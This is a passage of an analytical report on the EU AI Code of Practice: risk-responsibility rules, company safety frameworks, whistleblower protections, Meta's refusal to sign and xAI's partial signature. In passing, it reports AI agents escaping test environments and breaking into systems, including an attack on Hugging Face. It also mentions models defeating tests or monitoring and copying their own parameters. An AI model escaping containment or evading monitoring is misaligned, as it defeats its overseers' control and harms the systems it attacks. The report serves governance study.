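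Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest that "investigation" was too strong a word. According to ECO, she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always begins with requests for information and can open investigations later. The companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

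The new questions were about incidents, so they don't show whether the AI Office was satisfied with the answers on theft. Uuk reports that on 16 November the office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. By early December, the Commission had not announced any finding or fine over the protection of weights.

Checking the answers will be difficult. The AI Office had about 125 staff in October, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, but the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 200. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, warned that the office had far too few people for the risks it faces.

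The office's powers may matter as much as its size. It can test a model, but testing what the model can do won't reveal an unregistered copy of the weights or a badly protected encryption key. Mondaq mentions inspections of company premises only for certain AI systems, not for models. The office may therefore have to judge the security of weights largely from documents, including any outside security reviews. The Code requires a signatory to include available reviews in its Model Report, but a company that considers its own expertise adequate may have none to send.

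## Who is responsible for risk inside the company

The Code leaves many judgements to the company, including whether its security experts are good enough. Commitment 8 covers who makes these judgements and who checks them. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define who is responsible for what, Measure 8.2 requires it to give those people adequate resources, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The signatory must describe in its EU Framework how it divides these responsibilities, so the AI Office sees this even if the public doesn't.

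### The four responsibilities

In the Future of Life Institute's edition, the measure lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A signatory divides them among up to five levels of the organisation: the board in its supervisory role (or another suitable independent body), the top executives, the operational teams and, "if available", internal and external assurance providers such as auditors.

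The Code also describes one arrangement that is presumed to satisfy the measure. The table summarises this arrangement and the lighter version for small and mid-sized companies.

| Responsibility | Who has it | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole risk process | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body | One board member may have the main responsibility |
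| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or product development, with managers below them responsible for parts of the work | None |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | At least one executive, with no ban on running research or product development |
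| Assurance: telling the board whether the process is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an audit function or its equivalent, and by outsiders where appropriate | The board periodically assesses the process itself |

Suppose a head of research wants to release a new model. As the risk owner, she has to make sure it is safe enough, and she can change the training or delay the launch if it isn't. The chief risk officer assesses the risk and challenges her conclusions. Some months later, an internal auditor checks whether the process worked, for instance whether the risk officer received the test results before the decision. The auditor reports to the board committee, which can demand changes from both executives.

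The Code makes the head of research an owner of the risk because she controls the work that creates it. But her success also depends on finishing models, so she has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably. The third condition therefore requires a monitor who "must not also be responsible" for research or product development.

This scheme closely resembles the "three lines of defence", a model of risk management common in banking. Managers who take risks are the first line, specialists who monitor those risks are the second, and internal auditors are the third. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the model to AI companies more than two years before the Code. The paper gave ultimate responsibility for managing risk to the executives in charge of product development, and passed lower-level responsibility down to research leads or managers of individual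 products. The Code describes the same "cascading responsibility structure".

A signatory can comply with Measure 8.1 without meeting all four conditions. It may choose another arrangement that suits its structure and complexity, but it then loses the presumption and must be ready to show that the arrangement works. A company whose head of research also monitors risk is not automatically breaking the Code, but it would need to justify combining the two roles.

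### The EU's report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read this commitment. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because, it argues, that measure most needs clarification. It also sets priorities for all three measures, provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, and relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

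The report's legal analysis uses three common methods of interpretation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation considers the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation considers the provision's purpose. The report also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means that a duty shouldn't go further than its purpose requires, and *effet utile* means that a provision should be read so that it has practical effect.

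How much internal audit the Code requires depends on how it is interpreted. Read literally, "if available" suggests that a company with no internal auditors needn't hire any. But the same measure defines assurance as "internal and, as appropriate, external", which suggests that every company needs some internal assurance. Assurance is meant to give the board a view from people who don't run the process, and the provision would have little effect if a company could avoid it by having no auditors. On this reading, every company has to make someone responsible for assurance, but proportionality limits how much it has to do. It might hire one experienced auditor and buy in specialist help instead of building a department.

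The report presents its conclusions as practical recommendations, which don't bind companies as the Act does. But the Commission directorate that published them also houses the AI Office, so a signatory that departs from them should expect the Office to ask why.

### Three companies when the Code appeared

By July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published some account of who made decisions about risk. The next table compares the Code's four conditions with the frameworks then in force and the companies' own descriptions of the bodies named in them. It shows what the Code added to existing practice, not whether the companies comply today.

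| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of directors, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust consulted on policy changes | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Internal councils; no board committee named |
| Ownership | Chief executive, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates | No individual named |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also chief science officer | Safety Advisory Group; no separate executive named | AGI Safety Council, led by the chief AGI scientist |
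| Assurance | Outside review of procedures about once a year, plus internal reviews; no auditor named | No one named for the process as a whole | No one named |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had the broadest job of anyone in the three frameworks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, held the post. He and the chief executive together approved decisions to train or release models. He also oversaw how the company carried out its policy and received reports of violations. He fitted the Code's description of a risk owner very well, but the monitor has to be someone separate, so if he counted as an owner, nobody filled the monitor's role.

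Anthropic was stronger on oversight. Before a release that depended on the policy's main risk assessments, the chief executive and Kaplan had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. The Code asks for a specific committee or a suitable independent body. The trust might qualify as an independent body, but its role under the policy was mostly to receive information and give advice.

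Anthropic also came closest to providing assurance. It promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. That review would show whether the company had written a required report on time, but not whether the report's conclusions were sound. The Code requires assurance that the process is adequate, which is harder to establish.

**OpenAI** had the clearest match for the Code's oversight role. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, could demand information from management, and the board could reverse management's decisions. The chief executive or his delegate made the final release decision and accepted any remaining risk, which made him the risk owner.

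The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company, assessed the evidence and made recommendations. It did much of a monitor's work, but the framework didn't require any member to be an executive with no responsibility for research or products. According to the passages that METR quotes, the group also approved the threat models (accounts of how a model could cause harm) on which OpenAI based its thresholds. It would therefore have been poorly placed to judge them later. An internal auditor could have done so, but the framework didn't provide for one.

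Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three councils that might approve the response when a model set off an alert: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because the passage used "such as" and "and/or", it was unclear which councils had to approve.

The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how the company carried out the framework. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the council, so a senior researcher was again responsible for monitoring. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer and co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, might have qualified as a separate monitor, but the framework didn't give her that role.

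Councils run by executives are probably not independent enough to oversee those executives. The Code's glossary defines "independent external" but not "independent" alone, so a company could argue that such councils qualify. Google's parent, Alphabet, has an audit committee on its board, as listed companies must. The committee could have taken on oversight of systemic risk without much reorganisation, but Google's safety framework didn't mention it.

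All three companies had senior people or groups responsible for safety before the Code. None of their frameworks named an executive who monitored risk and was not involved in research or product development, or an internal auditor for the risk process. The companies may have had such people without saying so.

### What counts as accountability

METR found that all twelve policies contain accountability provisions, which is compatible with these gaps. It defines accountability as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight that encourages a company to carry out its policy properly. In its original 2024 survey, METR described the first three policies as expressing intentions to explore mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. A company can plan such oversight and still have the same executive create a risk and monitor it.

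Stelling and colleagues divide governance into more specific criteria. These include an executive who ensures the risk process runs properly but doesn't own the risk, a system for tracking risk levels over time, an internal audit function that can carry out independent reviews, and a strong risk culture. A policy that gives a board committee the final say could meet METR's definition and still score zero on some of these criteria.

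There is also little sign that outside checks fill the gap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers hire outsiders to test particular models and obtain certificates for their information security. It found little evidence that anyone provides assurance about governance across the whole company or about compliance with the safety frameworks. External checks also largely excluded risks from using a model inside the company before its release.

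Companies need governance audits as well as model evaluations because even a good model test can't reveal a bad decision process. Axios reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from test environments in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A model evaluation might have measured how well the agents could break out, but governance auditors would have asked who received the warnings, whether that person had the authority to stop the tests, and why nobody stopped them.

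### Money, people and computing power

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee how it allocates resources to the people with the four responsibilities. The resources must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. They must be appropriate for the risks, so a company with a much more dangerous model should normally provide more. The Code doesn't set a minimum for any of these resources.

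Computing power is on the list because safety staff need it for tests and compete for it with the teams that train new models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of much more capable AI. Less than a year later, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

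Measure 8.2 would have made the shortage a matter for OpenAI's leadership, and the AI Office could have asked how they had dealt with it, but it wouldn't have forced OpenAI to provide the 20%. That is a weaker safeguard than a fixed share. However, a fixed share would be arbitrary, and a developer could meet it by giving safety staff old hardware or access only when nobody else wanted the machines.

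Access to information may be even more important for a monitor than budget, since an executive who learns about a new model a week before launch can't do much about it. Under their July 2025 frameworks, Anthropic shared summaries of its main risk assessments with most of its staff, and OpenAI let employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

### Risk culture and whistleblowers

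A well-designed structure fails if people are afraid to use it, so Measure 8.3 of the Code requires "appropriate measures" to make sure that the people responsible for risk take a balanced approach to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice.

The measure gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

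- leaders explain the EU Framework clearly to staff;
- people can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks or giving biased assessments;
- anonymous surveys show that staff feel able to raise concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report;
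- workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year and can easily find it;
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

These are indicators, joined by "and/or", so a signatory doesn't have to meet all of them. Several depend on results, which are harder to achieve than writing a policy. For example, a company can't pass an anonymous survey unless its staff trust its speak-up policy. Outsiders can usually check only whether the whistleblower policy is public.

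Companies had reasons to protect employees who raise concerns before the Code. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

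By the time the Code appeared, OpenAI had published a policy on raising concerns and let any employee use it to report possible violations of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy allowed anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board if the report was about him. It also promised protection from retaliation and ruled out agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Both companies therefore already had much of what Measure 8.3 describes, at least in their written policies.

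The Code's passage on retaliation is broad in some ways. It covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and the creation of a hostile workplace. The information disclosed must concern systemic risk, and the person disclosing it needs reasonable grounds for believing it, but nobody has to prove that the company broke the law. This partly answers the open letter's complaint.

It is less clear whether the passage protects someone who goes to the press. The text refers to any person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. "Publishing" could stand on its own, which would include a newspaper article or a blog post, or it could belong with "to competent authorities", which would exclude them. The first reading makes more sense, since people don't normally publish something to an authority, but a cautious employee couldn't rely on it.

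Employees also have legal rights that don't depend on the Code. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the Code's recitals leave that directive unchanged. But many of the people who know most about these models work in California, where an EU rule is hard to enforce against an employer. California's Senate Bill 53 separately protects some of them by forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

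The experts who chaired the drafting thought that existing legal protection had gaps. They recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, with anonymous communication, deadlines for replies, clear rules on trade secrets and the same rights whistleblowers have when they report to national authorities. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that lets staff report confidentially and anonymously, but the tool can't by itself provide the rights the chairs wanted.

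### Banking rules in a young company

A structure designed for banks may suit many AI developers badly, because they are led by their founders, release models quickly and have few people who understand the most advanced systems. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research that identified three problems with internal audit in such companies: audits conflict with release schedules, specialists are scarce, and auditors struggle to stay independent of powerful founders. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a company with an annual audit would release roughly three models between audits.

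The shortage of specialists is the most serious of these problems. If only a few dozen people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, a rule that bars the person monitoring risk from doing research may exclude most of the best candidates. A chief risk officer hired from a bank would be independent, but might be unable to check what the researchers told her.

The Code allows for some of this by letting smaller companies combine roles and letting any company choose a different structure if it gives up the presumption. But the lighter conditions depend on a company's size, not its age, so OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to benefit, though both are young. EU rules generally count a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees, and as a small mid-cap if it has fewer than 750, with further limits on turnover or assets.

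Internal audit can also be less of a burden than feared if a company starts with governance. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Model audits are expensive, interfere most with releases and go out of date quickly. Governance audits cost the least, cause little delay and stay useful longer, because committees and decision rights change less often than models do. A company could use its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists for technical questions. Keeping the head of audit in-house would also limit how many outsiders see sensitive information, but it would make independence harder to guarantee.

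Separating risk monitoring from research leadership takes even fewer resources, since it requires only one executive with enough authority and a technical staff. That executive doesn't need to be the company's best researcher if she can hire or borrow people who know the models well. The case for separation is strongest in founder-led companies, because employees there may find it hardest to tell the head of research that a model isn't ready. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* also recommends following the example of financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use.

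Banking also shows that a separate risk officer can achieve little alone. Paul Moore had been head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank rescued in 2008. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast and had lost his job as a result. HBOS denied that this was the reason. A developer could appoint an executive who meets every condition in Measure 8.1 and still ignore or dismiss her. The AI Office will therefore learn more from what happened the last time a monitor objected to a release than from an organisation chart.

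## Meta's refusal to sign

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, made the announcement in a LinkedIn post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

In a passage quoted by the law firm UGGC Avocats, Kaplan wrote that Meta wouldn't sign because the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that this overreach would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. In that passage he doesn't name any specific measure or say which of the Code's three chapters he means.

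### Whether the safety chapter goes beyond the Act

The table compares three requirements of the safety chapter with the closest duty in Article 55 of the Act.

| Requirement in the safety chapter | Closest duty in Article 55 | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Fixed deadlines, and a deadline for the theft of model parameters |
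| Independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with some exceptions | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | The requirement that outsiders take part |
| An executive who monitors risk and doesn't run research or product development | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Rules on how the company organises itself |

The reporting deadlines are the easiest of the three to defend. The Act's phrase "without undue delay" has to mean some number of days, and the Code supplies one. On reporting, the Code goes beyond the Act only by covering the theft of model parameters, which isn't among the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

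Outside evaluation is closer to an extra duty, because the Code normally requires it for every systemic risk and Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. The drafters could argue that state-of-the-art testing includes independent testing, since leading developers already use outside evaluators.

Kaplan's complaint fits the third requirement best. The duty to mitigate implies some rule about responsibility, since a company can hardly reduce a risk that nobody is responsible for, but it doesn't obviously imply a rule that separates the monitor from the head of research. Even here, a signatory may choose another structure if it can show that the structure works.

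The safety chapter is much more detailed than Article 55 and in a few places more demanding, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration. Most of the detail explains how to carry out duties that Meta has whether or not it signs.

Meta's claim about legal uncertainty is stronger in one respect, because it is unclear whether the AI Office could fine a signatory for failing to report an incident that occurs during pre-release testing. Meta avoids that problem by not signing, but it must then work out for itself what the four short duties in Article 55 require.

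Some of the industry's objections had little to do with safety. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Boniface de Champris of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe said the final Code was overly prescriptive and went beyond the Act's scope, shortly before Kaplan did. But he thought the drafters had streamlined the safety measures and made the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs worse. The copyright chapter also requires companies to respect paywalls when they collect data and to keep their crawlers off websites known for piracy.

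The transparency chapter requires less. A company fills in a standard form about its model and gives the authorities information from it only when they formally request it.

Copyright may have influenced Meta's decision, but it can't be the whole explanation. Companies can sign the safety chapter by itself, as xAI did, and Meta didn't do that either.

### How others saw it

Kaplan cited a letter from more than 40 large European businesses that wanted the Commission to "stop the clock" on the new rules. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* gives the number as 44 and lists Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP among them. Geek News Central's *Meta Won't Sign EU's AI Code of Practice, Calling Its Guidelines Overreach* (2025) quotes a CNBC report that the letter's signatories, who also included the chip-equipment maker ASML, wanted a two-year delay. Most of these companies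 probably had more to lose as users of advanced models than as developers, which fits Kaplan's warning about businesses that build on such models.

The French developer Mistral had also asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral signed the Code anyway. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign too and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation citing legal uncertainty*.

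The Commission had presented the Code as something the industry helped write. When it was published, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said stakeholders had co-designed it and that it was "aligned with their needs".

IAPP reports that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, accused the Commission of allowing late changes to the Code that cut public transparency and weakened provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also objected that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. Civil society groups and safety advocates had complained throughout the drafting that the drafters gave in too easily to technology companies. Benifei said that developers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

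These critics spoke before Meta refused to sign, and their complaint is compatible with Kaplan's. The Code is strict about a company's internal procedures but requires it to publish little, so Meta could reasonably find it too strict and members of Parliament could reasonably find it too weak.

### What Meta has to do without a signature

Meta's refusal to sign didn't exempt it from anything in the AI Act. The Act gives older models a longer deadline, so Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, into compliance. That deadline doesn't cover the Muse models, which Meta launched in 2026.

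Meta must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for each of its duties. The European Commission notes beside its list of signatories that xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. In practice, Meta would have to show the AI Office its own framework, tests and security measures and explain why they are good enough, whereas a signatory can start from a text that the Commission has already accepted.

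If one of Meta's models contributed to an attack on a European hospital, Meta would have to decide what reporting the incident "without undue delay" means in the circumstances. A signatory would know from the Code how many days it has to report and which details the first report must contain. Meta could follow the Code's deadlines and use the Commission's form without signing, which would probably be the safest course, though it would then be doing voluntarily much of what it declined to promise.

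Signatories also got smaller benefits, including the AI Office's promise of leniency in the first year. They have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Meta presumably has no seat on the taskforce, so it has less influence over how the Commission interprets the rules that regulators may use to judge the company.

UGGC Avocats wrote in July 2025 that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. The firm called the Code's voluntary status "regrettable in a way". So far there is little public sign that the Commission has paid special attention to Meta. When the press began reporting on an investigation in October 2026, it named OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. Their agents' break-ins seem to have mattered more than whether they had signed the Code.

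### The framework Meta had in 2025

Meta (2025) had published its Frontier AI Framework in February, as it had promised at the Seoul summit. Meta began with disasters it wanted to prevent, worked out scenarios that could lead to them, and listed the abilities each scenario would require. Most developers instead begin with a dangerous ability and ask what harm it could do. One of the disasters Meta considered was an automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date software and good security. To cause it, a model would need to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

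This method suited the Code's requirement for risk scenarios well, and few other companies had published such scenarios. But the scope was much narrower than the Code's. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear or radiological weapons, loss of control, or manipulation other than large-scale fraud and scams, which it treated as a cyber risk.

Meta's framework had three risk levels. Meta would release a model at Moderate, withhold one at High until safeguards had reduced the risk to Moderate, and stop developing one at Critical. A model was Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model, so a model that only matched a dangerous competitor might never be rated Critical.

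Under its framework, Meta would pause development of a model that seemed to be Critical and look for other barriers that could keep the threat scenario from leading to disaster. For example, a model might teach a small group to make a biological agent that the group still couldn't spread. Meta would then add the missing step to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, which could lower the model's rating to High. Development would stay stopped only if no such barrier existed and Meta had not found adequate safeguards.

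Looking for a barrier makes sense, because a real one reduces the risk. But the procedure allowed Meta to revise its criteria after seeing what a particular model could do, when it had the strongest reason to want a favourable answer.

Meta also admitted that it had no definitive numbers for deciding how much a model helped an attacker. Senior staff made that judgement, whereas the Code requires measurable tiers. An online commentary, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, found Meta's cyber thresholds very high and its commitments very general.

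### The 2026 revision

Meta replaced this document on 7 April 2026 with version 2, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the next day, described the new version as "more rigorous". The METR survey and the SaferAI scores discussed earlier are based on the old version.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | The Code |
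|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | Adds loss of control; nuclear and radiological still under research | CBRN, cyber, loss of control and manipulation |
| Standard for the top level | Model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | The same, or further development could "substantially contribute" to one | Measurable tiers based on capabilities |
| Development at the top level | Stop until adequate safeguards are found | Continue only with validated safeguards | Continue only if risks are acceptable |
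| Published numbers | None for deciding the risk level | Some test scores and refusal rates | Measurable tiers, but no duty to publish them |
| Report on each major release | Model cards and research papers | A public "preparedness report" | A confidential Model Report |
| Review of the framework | No fixed interval | Every 12 months or sooner | Every 12 months or sooner |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changes the label for the Critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", according to its attached change log. This is a retreat in one way, because the introduction no longer plainly promises to stop. But the detailed text still bars Meta from continuing unless it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to the lowest level, whereas the old rule only required Meta to identify adequate safeguards. The new standard also covers a model that could contribute to a disaster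 while still in development, even if other models could do the same.

The revised rule is closer to Measure 4.2 of the Code, but Meta's framework is weaker on security. At the Critical level, Meta promises to protect a model's parameters only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", the same words it used in 2025. Commitment 6 has no exception for measures that cost too much.

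Version 2 of Meta's framework sets out some figures in advance that its competitors' frameworks lack. On a test of questions that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable result is safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% of requests that use typical methods of getting around safeguards. OpenAI published no comparable limit before it released GPT-6 Astra.

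This limit is quite loose, since a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests in an attack. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise the standard for more capable models, so they are weaker than a fixed rule. Outsiders can still see the figures and debate them.

The first cyber test is more cautious. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it as planned until harder tests are complete. A model that fails most of its attempts can reach that threshold, because a 13% chance of success on each attempt gives it about a 75% chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts.

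Meta's framework still doesn't cover manipulation, except for fraud and scams. For loss of control, it sets thresholds for models that could defeat Meta's tests or monitoring, but it leaves escape from containment for further research, including cases where a model copies its own parameters to another computer. A few months later, other companies' agents escaped, which made this look like the wrong order of priorities.

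Meta's definition of a "frontier" model could also leave out models that the Act covers. The definition includes any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model between the two figures comes under Meta's framework only if it is likely to be unusually capable in one of the three risk areas.

Meta makes its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for assigning a model's risk level and deciding whether to release it. The director carries out the risk assessments but works under the Chief AI Officer. If that officer also leads model development, as the title suggests, Meta lacks the independent monitor described in Measure 8.1. However, a separate internal team periodically reviews risk management, which provides some assurance.

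### Similar words, no signature

Parts of version 2 read as if Meta drew on the Code. Meta will review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it has been materially undermined. Measure 1.3 of the Code sets almost the same conditions. Meta also promises its risk director enough human, financial and computational resources, much as Measure 8.2 requires. It includes near misses among its sources for identifying new risks.

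Meta clearly omits only one of the Code's duties on updating a framework, the requirement in Measure 1.4 to give the AI Office access to each update within five business days. OpenAI's public document omits it too. Meta may have borrowed from the Code, its competitors or both. California's Senate Bill 53 probably explains other changes, such as the new channel for anonymous reports from staff.

Meta's reports on new models are also closer to what the Code requires. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the decision to launch the model and concludes that the remaining risks are acceptable. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published three months later, states that Meta couldn't rule out a High rating for chemical and biological risk or for cyber risk before safeguards. Meta judged that its safeguards brought both risks down to the lowest level,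 and released the model.

The timing of Meta's reports is less reliable. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, it still couldn't rule out that the model would rate High for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). A model card was available, but the full safety report was due "soon". Under the Code, Meta would have had to give the AI Office at least an interim Model Report by release day. Meta has promised only to publish its reports "in a timely manner".

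Meta may have changed its framework again by then. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that the company follows a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which could be a new version or just another new name. Whether Meta publishes the parameters of its Muse models will have separate consequences under the Code.

### Whether the gap explains the refusal

Meta probably did not refuse to sign the Code because it was too far from the company's existing practice. Meta's 2025 framework had all nine of METR's elements, and Stelling and colleagues scored it above those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, which all signed.

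These scores don't directly measure how closely a framework matches the Code. Meta's narrow list of risks was a gap, but signatories such as Microsoft and Amazon had similar ones.

A better explanation is that Meta objected to a regulator holding it to such commitments. Meta can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, as it did in 2026, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the earlier version. A signatory can also revise its EU Framework, but it has to send the AI Office the new text and its reasons, and it still has to meet the Code. Meta's business at the time also depended heavily on models that anyone could download, which makes several of the Code's post-release duties harder to carry out. Kaplan's post mentions neither reason, so both are inferences.

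### Meta signs a different code

A year later, Meta signed another EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers how companies mark and label text, images and other material made with AI. The nearly 200 signatories also included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations and sign EU's AI labeling* (2026).

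The two codes have the same legal form. Independent experts drafted both, the European Commission and the AI Board found both adequate, and companies can use either to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promotes the labelling code as a streamlined and predictable route to compliance, much as it promoted the earlier code. Meta evidently doesn't object to voluntary codes in general.

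Signing the labelling code meant less change for Meta. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, notes that the company announced its approach to identifying and labelling AI-generated content in February 2024. He also warns against a growing number of different labels and more regulatory complexity for developers. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* describes the second half of his statement as a warning about the regime Meta had just joined.

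Timing may also have mattered. Meta announced this signature five days before the labelling duties became binding. When it refused to sign the general-purpose Code in July 2025, the AI Office could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models for another year. The AI Office now has that power, but Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and Reinisch's statement doesn't mention the general-purpose Code.

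## xAI's signature of the safety chapter alone

On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would sign the Code's safety chapter but not the other two, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The announcement came thirteen days after Meta's refusal and two days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. xAI, which develops the Grok models, renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The Commission's list of signatories still used the old name in September.

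xAI gave its reasons in two sentences. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the opening words, "xAI supports AI safety". The company went on to call the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It didn't name any of those requirements, and it may have meant parts of the AI Act as well as the Code. The complaint about innovation fits the transparency chapter badly, since that chapter requires little more than a standard form.

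### What a partial signature covers

According to the European Commission, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to prove that it complies with the duties in that chapter. xAI must therefore prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, as Meta must for those two and safety.

Article 53 of the Act itself requires xAI to document its models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. According to *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), signatories of the transparency chapter promise to answer those companies' requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep their documentation for ten years. xAI can choose other deadlines and formats if it persuades the AI Office that they are adequate.

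The Commission suggests that companies in this position do a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's. xAI may therefore explain its copyright policy by comparing it with the copyright chapter it rejected. The Commission also warns that such companies may get more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

The AI Office probably loses little transparency. Under the safety chapter, xAI still has to describe each model's training method and data in a Model Report, and Measure 10.1 covers the extra documentation that the Act requires for models with systemic risk. Businesses that build on Grok lose more, since they can't hold xAI to the 14-day deadline.

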